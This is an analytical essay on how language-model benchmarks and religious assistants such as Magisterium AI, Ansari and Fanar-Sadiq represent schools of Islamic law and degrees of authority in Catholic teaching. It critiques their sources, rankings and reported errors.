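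Nobody seems to have published a test of whether language models can apply these rules, but researchers have built models for the language of the sources. *Introducing BEREL* (Shmidman, Guedalia and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for rabbinic Hebrew and reports tests on words that share a spelling but differ in meaning. In *Introducing DictaLM*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2023) released a text-generating model for rabbinic Hebrew alongside one for modern Hebrew. A model must tell such words apart to read Karo, but this ability doesn't show whether it will notice Isserles's gloss. Karo's code would be a good starting point for a test, because the glosses already mark many of the places where Ashkenazi and Sephardi practice differ.

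### Whether models know each school's rules

The evidence on Islamic law is better, and most of it concerns whether models give the right school's rule. Atif and colleagues built a question set called FiqhQA from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. It has 960 question-answer pairs, covering the four schools' rulings on 120 topics in worship, marriage and divorce, in both English and Arabic. Each model answered in its own words for a named school, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer matched the reference.

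The best of the six models, also GPT-4o, gave fully correct answers to 46% of the English questions and 28% of the Arabic ones. It was completely wrong on 17% and 19% respectively, and partly right on the rest. All the models did worse in Arabic, even though the encyclopedia is in Arabic.

*IslamicMMLU* criticises FiqhQA because its answers came from a single language model. This is only partly fair. FiqhQA's team took the rulings from the encyclopedia by hand, GPT-4o turned them into questions and answers, and Arabic speakers checked the results. GPT-4o therefore supplied only the wording, though this may have helped it when it was later tested on FiqhQA and used to mark the answers. On a sample of 96 answers, its marks agreed with those of human checkers about as well as the humans agreed with one another for Arabic, and slightly less well for English. Some of the partial marks are also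 too harsh, since Atif and colleagues concede that a model could lose credit for adding relevant but unrequested information.

The law questions in *IslamicMMLU* are meant to catch models that attribute a ruling to the wrong school, but the models that prepared the questions sometimes made the same mistake. The questions come from a single work, al-Jaziri's encyclopedia of the four schools. Three OpenAI models extracted its rulings, two others checked and corrected them, and GPT-5.1 wrote candidate questions. A professor of comparative law at al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 questions and approved 207. Two of the three he rejected had attributed a ruling to the wrong school. GPT-5.1 doesn't appear to have gained much from writing the questions, because it scored 81.5%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 89.1%.

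Claude Opus 4.5 was among the best models on hadith but scored only 72.7% on law. The paper lists confusion between schools as a recurring error but does not give its frequency.

The two studies give different impressions of which schools models know best. These are percentages of correct answers, with FiqhQA's open questions in the first three rows and *IslamicMMLU*'s multiple-choice questions in the last:

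| | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open questions, English | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, open questions, English | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, open questions, Arabic | 30 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, multiple choice, Arabic | 75.9 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 83.7 |

Atif and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law because the web has more Hanafi material. Their figures show Gemini scoring 16 points higher on Hanafi than on Maliki questions, close to GPT-4o's 19, although they write that Gemini shows no such gap. Another possible cause is that the Hanafi reference answers may be more accurate, because the researchers knew that school best and corrected several entries on that basis. That would not explain why GPT-4o's gap nearly disappears in Arabic, even though the questions and rulings were the same. More Hanafi material on the English-language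 web fits the results better, but nobody has tested this.

GPT-4o's scores in Arabic also rise from 28% on open questions to 78.5% on multiple choice. The questions come from different books, and a model can get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Recognising a ruling is also easier than producing it. Chatbot users don't supply four options, so the open questions are closer to ordinary use. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better on both.

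### When a model should decline to answer

Atif and colleagues also tested whether models would abstain when uncertain about a ruling. For a tenth of the questions, 48 in each language, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, and warned that it would otherwise go to jail. A stricter version of the prompt added further warnings.

With the milder prompt, GPT-4o answered every English question and got about 45% wrong. Gemini declined about 90% of the Arabic questions and made almost no errors, but it declined only 20% of the English ones and got about 40% wrong. Fanar, under the stricter prompt, declined 84% of the questions in Arabic and 4% in English. These differences suggest that the language of the question changed how cautious the models were far more than it changed what they knew. The sample is small, but differences this large are unlikely to be due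 to chance.

Gemini's 90% also has a drawback. Without a warning, Gemini gave fully or partly correct answers to 77% of the Arabic questions, so the warning must have led it to decline many that it could have helped with. Declining is also the wrong response to a disagreement between schools. A user who asks whether group prayer is obligatory should be told that the schools differ.

### Minority views within a school

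It is harder to test whether a model presents a rejected opinion as a school's rule, because the test needs questions on which jurists of the same school disagreed. Al-Jaziri's encyclopedia generally gives one ruling per school, and *IslamicMMLU* acknowledges that its questions therefore have limited coverage of minority opinions within schools.

IslamicLegalBench, by Elmahjub and colleagues, comes closer. It has 718 items across 13 kinds of task and covers the four Sunni schools, two Shia schools (the Twelver and the Zaydi) and the Zahiri school, which stays close to the literal wording of the Qur'an and hadith. Its 38 source texts span about 1,200 years and include *al-Insaf*, which the Hanbali jurist al-Mardawi wrote to identify the strongest opinion in his school.

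The best model, GPT-5, answered 67.65% of questions correctly and had a "hallucination" rate of 21.25%. That rate counts every answer the judge scored as incorrect, plus partly correct answers that contained an invented or misattributed detail, so it does not measure how often the model made up citations.

Both figures are averages of the scores on the 13 tasks, so a task with 267 items counts as much as one with 5. If every item counted equally, GPT-5 would have about 77% correct and 17% hallucination. That isn't clearly a better measure, because the 267-item task only requires saying whether a named book discusses a given topic, which is easy for most models.

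The 5-item task, which matters most here, asks models to compare rival opinions across schools or within one. A sample item contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf and requires the model to justify the well-known rule. GPT-5 got 3 of the 5 right when it saw worked examples first and 1 without them. Five questions are too few to support any conclusion about how well models rank opinions, but the task can still distort the overall results, because one more correct answer raises a model's total by 1.5 points and GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 2.

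In a larger task of 83 items, models must determine whether a book mentions another jurist's view on a point and, if so, whose. No model scored above 47%. GPT-5 was partly right on another 37%, and Elmahjub and colleagues explain that such answers often correctly identify a disagreement but attribute the opinion to the wrong person. A user who checked such an answer against a book could confirm that jurists disagreed and still miss the misattribution.

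The answer key should be used with some caution. To illustrate how models invent details, the paper shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 listing Abu Hanifa's conditions for a forward sale, in which a buyer pays now for goods that arrive later, from a Hanafi handbook by al-Quduri. The model said that the contract must name the place of delivery and that the goods must be available. The key, which has six conditions, counts both requirements as inventions. But in the usual text of the handbook, Abu Hanifa has seven conditions, and the seventh is the place of delivery for goods that are costly to transport. A little earlier, al-Quduri also requires that the goods exist from the contract until the delivery date. Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani did not think the contract had to name the place, so the Hanafi school's own authorities disagreed on this point. Another question in the benchmark relies on the same count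 of six, though one mistake doesn't discredit 718 items.

### Which school a model chooses by default

When a user doesn't name a school, a model that gives only one ruling has to choose between schools. *IslamicMMLU* tests for a preference with 800 questions that each have four valid options, one for each Sunni school. The model can reply only with a letter. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time.

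The researchers measured departures from 25% with a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the number of times the model chose a school, and E is the number expected if it had no preference, 200 out of 800. A larger χ² makes chance a less likely explanation. Because the researchers tested 26 models, some would show a preference by luck, so they required a probability below 0.05/26, or about 0.0019. With four options, χ² must exceed about 14.9 to meet this threshold.

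The paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 met the threshold, with a χ² of 16.06, but it also reports that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. On 800 questions, that is 285 answers instead of the 200 expected from an even split, which contributes about 36 to χ². The other three schools add at least 12 more, even if the model divided its remaining answers evenly among them. GPT-5.1 would then have a χ² of at least 48, far above Opus's. The Arabic models that chose Hanafi answers 32–33% of the time would also pass the threshold.

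These statements can both be true only if the researchers counted fewer than about 250 of GPT-5.1's answers. Other scores in the paper suggest that they used only part of the question set. The paper says that the models answered 3,200 other law questions, including 780 that compare schools. Yet 25 of the 26 published scores for comparative questions match multiples of 1/35 after rounding, such as 80.0% (28 of 35) and 82.9% (29 of 35). The other published law scores fit a total of about 795 questions. If the preference results also came from a quarter of the set, or about 200 questions, GPT-5.1's χ² could be as low as 12 and the two statements would agree. This is a guess, since the paper mentions no such sample. Until the researchers clarify this, the preference results are best treated as tentative.

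The paper's explanation for the Hanafi preference, that Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf, also looks wrong. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali, and the Maliki school has a long history in several of the smaller Gulf states.

The answer options also make the results hard to interpret. One sample question is about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The marriage is valid in the Hanafi option and invalid or void in the other three, for slightly different reasons. A model that follows the majority will never choose the Hanafi answer to this question, and its choice among the other three may depend more on their wording than on any preference for a school.

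Gemini 3 Flash chose the four schools almost equally often, but even a perfect balance would not be ideal, because a user who asks several questions could get rules from different schools. Jurists have long warned about combining rules in this way. Under Shafi'i law, a man loses his ritual purity if he touches the skin of a woman he is not closely related to, but not if he bleeds. The reverse is true under Hanafi law. A man who touches such a woman, bleeds, and then prays without washing could cite a genuine ruling that neither event broke his purity, one from each school, but both schools would consider his prayer invalid.

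The preference test can't show whether a model would mention the disagreement if it were free to, because even a model that normally explains all four positions has to choose one letter. Some tests that allow longer answers may also discourage such explanations. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Islamic finance in Arabic, uses a language model to score answers to requests for religious rulings. The judge gives up to 4 of 10 points for covering the core ruling, and it separately flags answers that contradict the central ruling or avoid giving a clear one. This works when the law is settled, but jurists disagree about some common products, such as organised tawarruq, in which a bank arranges for a customer to buy goods on credit and immediately sell them for cash. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled against it in 2009, while Malaysia's central Shariah council permits it. An answer that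 explained both positions could lose points for being evasive, even though one that gave only the ruling in the answer key could get full marks.

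## Degrees of authority in Catholic teaching and the case of Magisterium AI

Unlike Sunni Islam and Judaism, Catholicism has a central teaching authority, the magisterium, which the pope and bishops exercise. They rarely use it to settle a question permanently, and most of their teaching binds Catholics less strictly than these definitive rulings do. A chatbot can therefore quote a genuine papal document that is still in force, yet mislead the user about how firmly the Church holds the teaching.

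Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant named after the Church's teaching authority, answers from a library of Church documents and scholarly works. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) describes the assistant and the degrees of authority in Catholic teaching that it has to convey.

### What Catholics owe to each kind of teaching

A solemn definition is the rarest kind of teaching. Under canon 749 of the Code of Canon Law, the pope teaches infallibly (without the possibility of error) when, as teacher of all Catholics, he definitively proclaims that they must hold a doctrine about faith or morals. A council of the world's bishops can do the same together with the pope.

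The bishops can also teach infallibly without meeting if, in union with the pope, they agree that Catholics must hold a particular doctrine definitively. Theologians call this the infallible ordinary and universal magisterium. Ang notes that it is hard to identify because the bishops are scattered around the world, so theologians look mainly to the pope's ordinary teaching for evidence of it. Identifying it is also hard with a search tool that returns individual documents, because no single document shows what all the bishops taught.

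Most other official teaching on faith and morals is authentic but non-definitive. Here "authentic" means that the teacher has authority, whereas for a hadith it means the Prophet really said the words.

Canons 750 and 752 set out the assent, or acceptance, that Catholics owe to each kind:

| Teaching | How the Church taught it | What Catholics owe it |
|---|---|---|
| God took Mary body and soul into heaven | Solemn definition by Pius XII (1950) | Belief, as something God revealed (canon 750, first part) |
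| Deliberately killing an innocent person is always gravely wrong | Ordinary and universal magisterium, as John Paul II confirmed in 1995 | Belief, as something God revealed (canon 750, first part) |
| The Church cannot ordain women as priests | Ordinary and universal magisterium, according to the Vatican's doctrinal office (1995) | Firm and definitive acceptance (canon 750, second part) |
| The death penalty is inadmissible | Revised paragraph of the Catechism (2018) | Religious submission of intellect and will (canon 752) |

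The second part of canon 750 covers doctrines that the Church needs in order to guard or explain what God revealed, even if God did not reveal them directly. "Religious submission" is weaker than either kind of assent in canon 750. A Catholic should sincerely try to accept a teaching that calls for it, but the Church has not ruled out revising that teaching. Theologians disagree about how much dissent this allows.

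Canon 749 ends with the rule that nobody should treat a doctrine as infallibly defined unless it clearly has been. This rule would be useful in a chatbot's instructions.

### Why the type of document is not enough

A developer could rank documents by type, with council decrees at the top, then encyclicals (formal letters from the pope, usually to the whole Church), and interviews at the bottom. This would often help, but sentences in the same document can differ greatly in authority.

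Pius XII's document on Mary has more than forty paragraphs of history, liturgy and argument, but only one sentence defines the doctrine. As Ang explains, the supporting arguments and biblical references around an infallible definition are not themselves infallible. A search tool that split the document into passages and labelled each one "solemn definition" would overstate the authority of almost all of them. The Second Vatican Council (1962–65) was as solemn as a gathering of bishops can be, but it chose not to define any new dogmas.

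The Catechism contains teachings of every degree of authority. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, who oversaw its preparation, explained that each doctrine in it has only the authority it already had outside the Catechism. An answer that begins "The Catechism teaches" can therefore be stating either a dogma or a revisable judgement.

*Lumen Gentium*, the council's constitution on the Church, gives three signs of how much weight a pope intends his teaching to have: the character of the document, how often he repeats the doctrine, and the way he expresses it (section 25). The type of document is therefore only part of the evidence.

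Repetition counts differently in Catholic teaching than in hadith, because each pope who repeats a doctrine teaches it again. The USCCB report on a 2024 demonstration describes Magisterium AI citing six official documents for the Church's esteem for Muslims. Six citations from different popes would be evidence of the doctrine's weight, provided that the answer showed who had taught it and when.

Informal remarks are the hardest to assign a degree of authority. One user asked Longbeard, the company behind Magisterium AI, to leave out popes' in-flight interviews. Ang objects that the weight of a teaching depends on its content, not on how the pope communicates it, and that a pope could in principle define a dogma at a press conference on a plane. He also cites Pope Francis, who told an Argentine newspaper in 2014 that his constant statements and homilies were magisterium. Ang is right that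 an informal setting does not prevent a teaching from being authoritative, but he gives the setting too little weight as evidence. *Lumen Gentium* treats the character of a document as evidence, and canon 749 requires a definition to be unmistakable, so an unscripted remark will usually carry little weight unless the pope says otherwise.

### What the library contains

The library grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 in April 2025, according to company figures that Ang reports. By then about 510,000 people had used the assistant and had sent it just over two million prompts, or roughly four each.

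The library also contains scholarly works by theologians and saints, which are not magisterium. In April 2024 the USCCB report listed more than 5,700 official documents and 2,300 scholarly ones. An undated copy of Longbeard's homepage lists 25,115 official documents and 4,344 theological and philosophical works in a separate "Scholarly Mode". By these counts, the scholarly share fell from about 29% to 15%. Forbes Croatia puts the total at more than 32,000 in 2026 and reports that the system runs on existing Gemini and GPT models.

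Users could easily misunderstand what "official" covers. Hallow's *Magisterium AI FAQ*, written for users of the assistant in its Catholic prayer app, says the assistant's sources belong to the "Ordinary and Extraordinary Magisterium" and includes the Bible and the writings of saints among them. The Bible is not part of the magisterium, because Catholics regard it as the word of God, which the magisterium serves. A saint's writings belong to the magisterium only if the saint was teaching officially as a pope or bishop. Longbeard's homepage lists Augustine and Aquinas among the scholarly works.

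Longbeard gave Ang access to feedback from more than 350 users. Over 11% of it concerned the library, more than any other subject. Users asked for sources beyond official documents in over 6% of the feedback, and in over 4%, about 15 people, they asked the system to distinguish among documents. People who send feedback may not be typical, and the fact that few asked for this distinction does not show that other users understood the differences.

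Ang sides with those who wanted more scholarship, because popes and councils have never ruled on many of the questions people ask. He asked Magisterium AI why the Holy Spirit came only after Jesus had ascended to heaven. It cited the rite of confirmation, an encyclical and a papal message, which have high standing but were little help with the question, and it produced seven rather vague paragraphs. Ang found a better answer on Catholic Answers, a website that explains and defends the faith. That answer took two paragraphs and was based on a passage from the Letter to the Hebrews.

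### Ang's tests

In January 2025 Ang put three difficult questions to Magisterium AI and compared its answers with those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Truthly, another Catholic app. One question was how the Catechism's rejection of the death penalty fits with the view of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, that killing a dangerous criminal can be praiseworthy when it protects the community. Magisterium AI answered that doctrine had developed since Aquinas's time and that modern states can protect the public in other ways. Gemini declined to answer, and Ang thought Magisterium AI's answer was better structured and more complete than those of ChatGPT and Truthly, but otherwise comparable.

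The question was a fairly easy test of whether the system can rank sources, because Ang supplied both texts and the Catechism is both newer and more authoritative than a theologian's opinion. Reconciling the Catechism with an earlier pope's teaching would be harder. Innocent III, for example, required some former Waldensians (members of a movement the Church had condemned) to profess that the state can execute criminals without mortal sin.

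Ang's prompt also cites the wrong part of the *Summa Theologiae* for the Aquinas passage. It gives question 64, article 2 of the first part, which is about whether demons are fixed in evil. The passage is in the article with the same number in the second half of the second part. None of the answers Ang excerpts mentions the mistake.

Another question was about who can ordain clergy. Under Canon 1012, the minister of ordination is a consecrated bishop, but three fifteenth-century popes allowed abbots who were priests but not bishops to ordain. Boniface IX let the abbot of St Osyth in Essex ordain priests in 1400, Martin V gave a German abbot power to confer all orders for five years in 1427, and Innocent VIII let the abbot of Cîteaux ordain deacons in 1489.

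Magisterium AI replied that bishops hold the primary authority to ordain and that popes had made exceptions to meet the needs of monasteries. Ang found this plausible and nuanced, but the answer cited only the Code of Canon Law and gave no source for its historical explanation, which an attribution check would mark as unsupported. ChatGPT said flatly that such ordinations would be invalid, although, as Ang notes, the Church has never declared invalid any ordination under these grants. Gemini answered this time, about as well as Magisterium AI.

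A better answer would have mentioned that Boniface withdrew his grant in 1403, after the bishop of London objected. Longbeard's homepage lists Denzinger, a standard collection of Church teaching that includes the three popes' grants, so the system may now be able to cite them.

These judgements come from one theologian and cover only a few answers, so they don't measure accuracy. Ang also relied on Longbeard for some of his material and thanks its founder, Sanders, for feedback on the article, but he still reports several failures.

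### Leaving a document out

One failure involved *Fiducia Supplicans*, a declaration that the Vatican's doctrinal office issued in December 2023. It allows priests to give short, spontaneous blessings to same-sex couples and others whose unions the Church does not recognise, but not to bless the unions. In May 2025 Ang asked Magisterium AI about the nature of blessings and explicitly told it to disregard the declaration. The system still cited the declaration, in both its standard mode and a slower "Reasoning Mode".

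Restricting an answer to one document worked better than excluding one. When Ang asked what a particular letter by John Paul II taught about sex in marriage, the system used only that letter. Exclusion possibly worked less well because a request to leave out *Fiducia Supplicans* still contains its title, which could cause the search to retrieve it. A filter that removed the document before the search would avoid this.

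A historian studying blessings before 2023 has a good reason to exclude the declaration. Someone who dislikes it could use the same filter to get an account of Catholic teaching that omits a current official document. The answer should therefore mention what the user has excluded.

The opposite failure had occurred a year earlier. According to the USCCB report, four months after the declaration appeared, Magisterium AI answered "no" when asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship. The system may have relied on a 2021 ruling against blessing same-sex unions, or the new document may not have been in its library. Sanders responded that the system's answers may not all be perfect and that people should talk to a human being if one seems wrong. That advice is little help to a user with no reason to suspect that a newer document exists.

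### Recency, authority and form

Ang proposes three criteria for ranking the sources. The first is recency, which favors newer documents. This works best for law, where the 1983 Code of Canon Law replaced the 1917 Code, much as a later ruling can abrogate an earlier one in Islamic law. It works less well for doctrine. A program that sorted only by date would rank a homily from this year above the 1950 definition of Mary's Assumption, even though the definition has more authority.

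The second criterion, authority, is meant to correct this. Ang points out that Aquinas often deserves more weight than later theologians such as William of Ockham. He also reports an academic's worry that the system would inevitably favour modern documents because its library lacked many older Latin texts. But all his examples of authority compare theologians or editions of the Bible. He never uses the degrees of magisterium he set out earlier, although they would rank official documents much more clearly.

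The third criterion is form, meaning how a source expresses a truth. When a user asked in July 2023 why the Church does not ordain women, Magisterium AI quoted a passage from the *Summa* that describes women as in a "state of subjection". Ang argues that Aquinas's wording does not remain valid in the same way as the truths he expresses. By May 2025, the system's answer to the same question drew on the Catechism and John Paul II's 1994 letter on the subject.

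The attribution "Aquinas wrote in the *Summa*" is also not quite accurate, because the passage comes from a supplement that his followers compiled after his death. Removing the quotation was sensible for an answer about current teaching, but a user who asked how medieval theologians defended the rule would still need to see it.

Ang leaves open how developers should combine the three criteria. Two of his own examples show why recency cannot work alone.

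### Paragraph 2267 and unbaptised infants

From 1997 until 2018, paragraph 2267 of the Catechism allowed the death penalty if it was the only way to defend human lives, while stating that such cases were very rare, if not practically non-existent. Pope Francis replaced this with a text that calls the death penalty "inadmissible". The paragraph kept its number, so a citation of "Catechism 2267" does not show which version the writer used. Someone who checks an accurate answer against an older printed copy, which still has the earlier text, could conclude that the chatbot had misquoted the Catechism.

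Choosing the most recent text gives the right result here because a pope deliberately replaced one official text with another. But the date does not show how authoritative the new text is. The new text is not a solemn definition, and some Catholic writers, including the philosopher Edward Feser, argue that the Church had already taught irreversibly that the death penalty can be legitimate in principle. The Vatican's doctrinal office describes the change as a development that does not contradict earlier teaching. An assistant can cite the 2018 paragraph as the Church's current teaching without calling it a dogma.

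The recency criterion fails in the second example. Many medieval theologians held that infants who die unbaptised go to limbo, a state of natural happiness without the vision of God. Ang argues that "more recent magisterial teaching" should outweigh this theory, citing *The Hope of Salvation for Infants Who Die Without Being Baptised* (2007) as his example.

That document comes from the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office. Pope Benedict XVI approved its publication, but this did not make it papal teaching. The commission found reasons to hope that God saves these infants, but did not claim to know that he does, and it accepted that limbo remains a possible theological opinion.

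The better source is paragraph 1261 of the Catechism, which entrusts these infants to God's mercy and allows hope for their salvation. The paragraph dates from 1992, so a program that ranked newer texts higher would place the advisory study above it. The Vatican publishes the commission's work alongside official teaching on its website, so a program that inferred a document's authority from where it appears could mistake the study for magisterium, as a theologian can. Each document needs a record of who issued it and in what capacity.

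### Women deacons

The clearest published example of Magisterium AI misstating a degree of authority is in Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching* (Zagano, 2025). Zagano, an American scholar who served on a papal commission on women deacons and supports ordaining them, says she asked the system three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. Its output concluded that "the Church definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons", relied partly on two recent articles from an academic journal she calls conservative, and implied that Pope Francis's statements about women priests also apply to deacons.

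The word "definitively" is wrong. John Paul II's 1994 letter is about ordaining women as priests, and the Church has made no equivalent ruling on deacons. The final document of a worldwide synod, which Francis approved in 2024 as part of his ordinary magisterium, leaves women's access to the diaconate an open question. According to Zagano, the system claimed that the document was only about diaconal ministries without ordination, a limit that is not in the document.

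Francis had said something different a few months earlier. In an American television interview in May 2024, he replied "no" when asked about women deacons with holy orders. A system that ranked sources by speaker alone would treat the interview and the synod document as equal. The signs in *Lumen Gentium* favour the synod document because it is a formal text that Francis chose to publish.

Two weeks after Zagano's column appeared, the Vatican published the conclusions of a second commission, under Cardinal Giuseppe Petrocchi. It advised against admitting women to the diaconate as a degree of holy orders and called this assessment strong, but it did not consider a definitive judgement possible for now. The commission was advisory too, so its report is not magisterium. Its conclusion is close to the system's "no" but contradicts the system's "definitively". A user could learn roughly where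 the Vatican is leaning and still wrongly believe that no Catholic may question that position.

Zagano's other objections vary in strength. The system said that deacons represent Christ as head of the Church in the same way as priests and bishops. She is right to object, because Benedict XVI changed canon law in 2009 to distinguish deacons from priests and bishops on this point. She also objects to its claim that no woman was ever sacramentally ordained as a deacon, which she says goes "against all evidence". Historians agree that some ancient churches had rites for ordaining women deacons, but disagree about whether these were equivalent to the ordination of men. The system presented one side of this dispute as fact, and Zagano nearly does the same with the other.

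Three attempts at one question are not enough to show that the programmers look for documents they like, as Zagano suggests. The articles may have ranked high because they were about women deacons, while official documents mention the subject only briefly. If Longbeard limits scholarly works to Scholarly Mode, Zagano may have been using that mode, or the separation may not have worked. In either case, the answer used journal articles to support a claim about definitive teaching, which no journal article can establish.

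### The developer's defence

A search found no reply from Longbeard to Zagano, but eight days before her column Sanders (2025) had answered another critic, Lily Abadal, in *In Defense of Catholic AI*. He argued that most people online who have questions about the faith are choosing between Magisterium AI and a secular chatbot, not between Magisterium AI and a priest. He also argued that priests and catechists make mistakes too, and that Magisterium AI is more faithful to Church teaching than the average lay Catholic and even many clergy.

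The comparison with other chatbots is fair, and Ang's tests slightly support it, but Sanders offers no measurements for the comparison with clergy. An error about authority may do more harm in an assistant named after the magisterium, because users have more reason to trust it on this point. A Catholic might check the word "definitively" in an answer from ChatGPT but assume that Magisterium AI's developers had already checked it.

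In a December lecture in London, *The Church's Mission in the Age of...*, Sanders (2025) said that the system is "not an oracle" and that it cites its sources so that users can read them. For Zagano's question, the links would have led to real articles that made the arguments the system attributed to them. To discover the error, a reader would also have had to know that journal articles cannot make a teaching definitive, and then find the synod document. In Religion News Service's *Silicon Valley bishop, two Catholic AI experts weigh in on AI evangelization* (2024), Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose said that AI can help with research, but that a believer doing theology has to judge the credibility and authority of each source.

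Scholars and priests can reasonably take on that work, but many of the people Sanders hopes to reach cannot. Longbeard could help them by showing next to each citation who issued the document and whether the passage is a definition, ordinary teaching or a theologian's opinion. A search found no public description of how Magisterium AI ranks its sources in 2026, or whether it uses any of Ang's criteria. Forbes Croatia reports that Longbeard expects to launch its own model, Ephrem, in 2027. Ephrem is supposed to identify the Church teachings and saints relevant to a user's question and then suggest readings, prayers and habits, so it too will need to distinguish what the Church requires from what a saint recommended.

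## How religious assistants select, rank and label their sources

The developers of two Islamic assistants, Ansari and Fanar-Sadiq, have described their designs in more detail than Longbeard has. Both use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a source passes through five stages before a user sees it in a citation:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the texts | Books, databases and websites | A library |
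| Attaching data | The library | Passages with details such as author, grade and school |
| Ranking | The passages and the user's question | A short list of passages |
| Instructing the model | The short list, the question and the developer's rules | An answer with citations |
| Showing the source | The answer and the details of its sources | What the user sees on the screen |

Information about a source's standing can be lost at any of these stages, and later stages rarely recover it. If a library contains no grades, a model instructed to mention them has to rely on what it learned in training.

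### Choosing the texts

Each of Ansari's four search tools passes the query to an outside service. In an older version that Kadous and colleagues published, a service called Kalemat handled searches of both the Qur'an and the hadith. Using outside services saves a small project a lot of work, but their operators decide which editions and grades Ansari can use.

MufassirQAS, an early design for Turkish users that ran on GPT-3.5, had its own library. In *Improving LLM Reliability with RAG in Religious Question-Answering*, Alan, Karaarslan and Aydin (2025) list its contents as a Turkish translation of the Qur'an with commentary, the six Sunni hadith collections, and a handbook of belief and practice. They argue that all Islamic scholars accept these works, so the answers favour no sect. But Twelver Shia Muslims have their own four hadith collections, so the selection itself favours Sunni Islam.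 It is also unclear which hadith the library held, because the paper's word counts list *Hadislerle İslam*, a modern thematic work, instead of the six collections.

Developers can also treat a text's inclusion in their database as proof that it is authentic. MCP Directory, a catalogue of tools for AI assistants, advertises a search tool with more than 21,641 "authentic" hadith. The tool's sources include the collections of Abu Dawud and al-Tirmidhi, which both contain the poorly attested hadith of Mu'adh. The tool also lets users filter hadith by grade, which would be of little use if all of them were authentic.

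### Attaching grades and schools

Ansari's hadith search returns a grade with each report. This is more than many systems provide, but Kadous and colleagues do not list the critic's name among the details it returns. Without the name, the model can't tell whether "weak" is the view of nearly all critics or of one strict critic.

A hadith dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, has a better format. It lists each grade with the critic who gave it and records which school each collection belongs to. For the China saying, such a list could include "weak" from al-Bayhaqi, "fabricated" from Ibn al-Jawzi and "good" from al-Fattani. A model that received all three could describe the disagreement accurately.

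Hadith can also enter an answer through other books that quote them. The example passage that Alan and colleagues print from MufassirQAS is a commentary on Qur'an 4:32 that retells a report from al-Tirmidhi's collection. The attached data include the commentary's title, authors, publisher and line numbers, but no grade for the report. Ansari could have the same problem when its legal encyclopedia quotes a hadith, because only its hadith search returns grades.

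### Ranking the passages

MufassirQAS gave its model the five passages most similar to the question. Fanar-Sadiq also selects passages by similarity, from a library that mixes the Qur'an and hadith with classical law, modern fatwas (scholars' answers to legal questions) and articles. According to Abbas and colleagues, it discards passages below a minimum similarity and by default keeps up to twelve. Optional steps can refine the order and ensure a variety of sources, but the ranking they describe does not use grades. A recent article that uses the same words as the user could therefore rank above the standard handbook of the user's school of law.

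In Ansari, the model also affects the ranking by choosing which tools to use. Kadous and colleagues counted the searches in 22,081 conversations:

| Source searched | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Qur'an | 51.6% |
| Hadith | 43.8% |
| Encyclopedia of Islamic law | 34.1% |
| Encyclopedia of Qur'an commentary | 3.2% |

Because the model consulted commentary infrequently, it may miss abrogation. A search may return 2:240, on the widow's year, without the information that most jurists consider the ruling replaced, which a commentary on the verse would probably include. The legal encyclopedia may fill this gap in some answers, but in most conversations the model consulted neither reference work or only the encyclopedia.

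### Instructing the model

Ansari's developers publish its system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Under these instructions, Ansari may cite hadith only from search results and may not attribute a ruling to a scholar without a reference. Its answers about what is obligatory or forbidden must rest on direct evidence. Where scholars disagree, it should emphasise any consensus, present the main positions, and avoid promoting minority opinions as mainstream.

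The model can follow the rule about minority opinions only if it can recognise one. A passage from the legal encyclopedia may name the schools on each side of a question, but a single hadith does not show how many jurists follow it. The hadith rules listed by Kadous and colleagues include admitting uncertainty but not telling the user that a hadith is weak, though the list is only a selection from the prompt.

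Fanar-Sadiq's instructions for legal questions rank the Qur'an first, followed by authentic hadith, consensus and analogy. But for each passage, Abbas and colleagues list only the source, category, author, language, web address, position and relevance score, with no authenticity grade. The model therefore has to favour authentic hadith without a reliable way to identify them. Inclusion in al-Bukhari's collection is a reasonable sign that a report is authentic, but al-Tirmidhi's collection contains reports of several grades.

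Models also don't always follow instructions. In *Generative AI for Islamic Texts*, El Ganadi, Aftar and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer only from al-Bukhari's collection and to give a fixed reply when it found nothing there. On prompts that contained fabricated hadith, it was 72% accurate, and adding worked examples to the instructions did not improve accuracy. When a program searched the collection first and gave the fixed reply if no hadith was similar enough, accuracy rose to 100%. Newer models probably follow such rules better than GPT-4, but a program can enforce them more reliably than a prompt can.

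### Showing the source

Ansari gives exact verse numbers and full hadith references, so users can look up the passages. Its search also passes the hadith's authenticity grade to the model, but the model could leave the grade out of its answer. Kadous and colleagues don't report how often users see it.

MufassirQAS showed the retrieved passages next to its answers, which helps readers check whether a passage supports a claim, but it showed no grades for the passages. Alan and colleagues also noticed that some answers contained details that GPT-3.5 had added from its general knowledge because they were not in the library. A user who saw a list of respected books beside such an answer could easily assume that the books supported all of it.

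The MufassirQAS paper lists definite answers among the system's strengths. When asked whether there is evolution according to Islam, ChatGPT described the question as complex, while MufassirQAS gave a clear statement and an explanation. But Muslims disagree about evolution, so the clearer answer may have been less accurate.

A program could copy a hadith's grade and the critic's name from a database instead of relying on the model to supply them. Fanar-Sadiq handles supplications (short prayers for particular occasions) this way, copying the Arabic text, translation and reference unchanged.

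### What Ansari's results show

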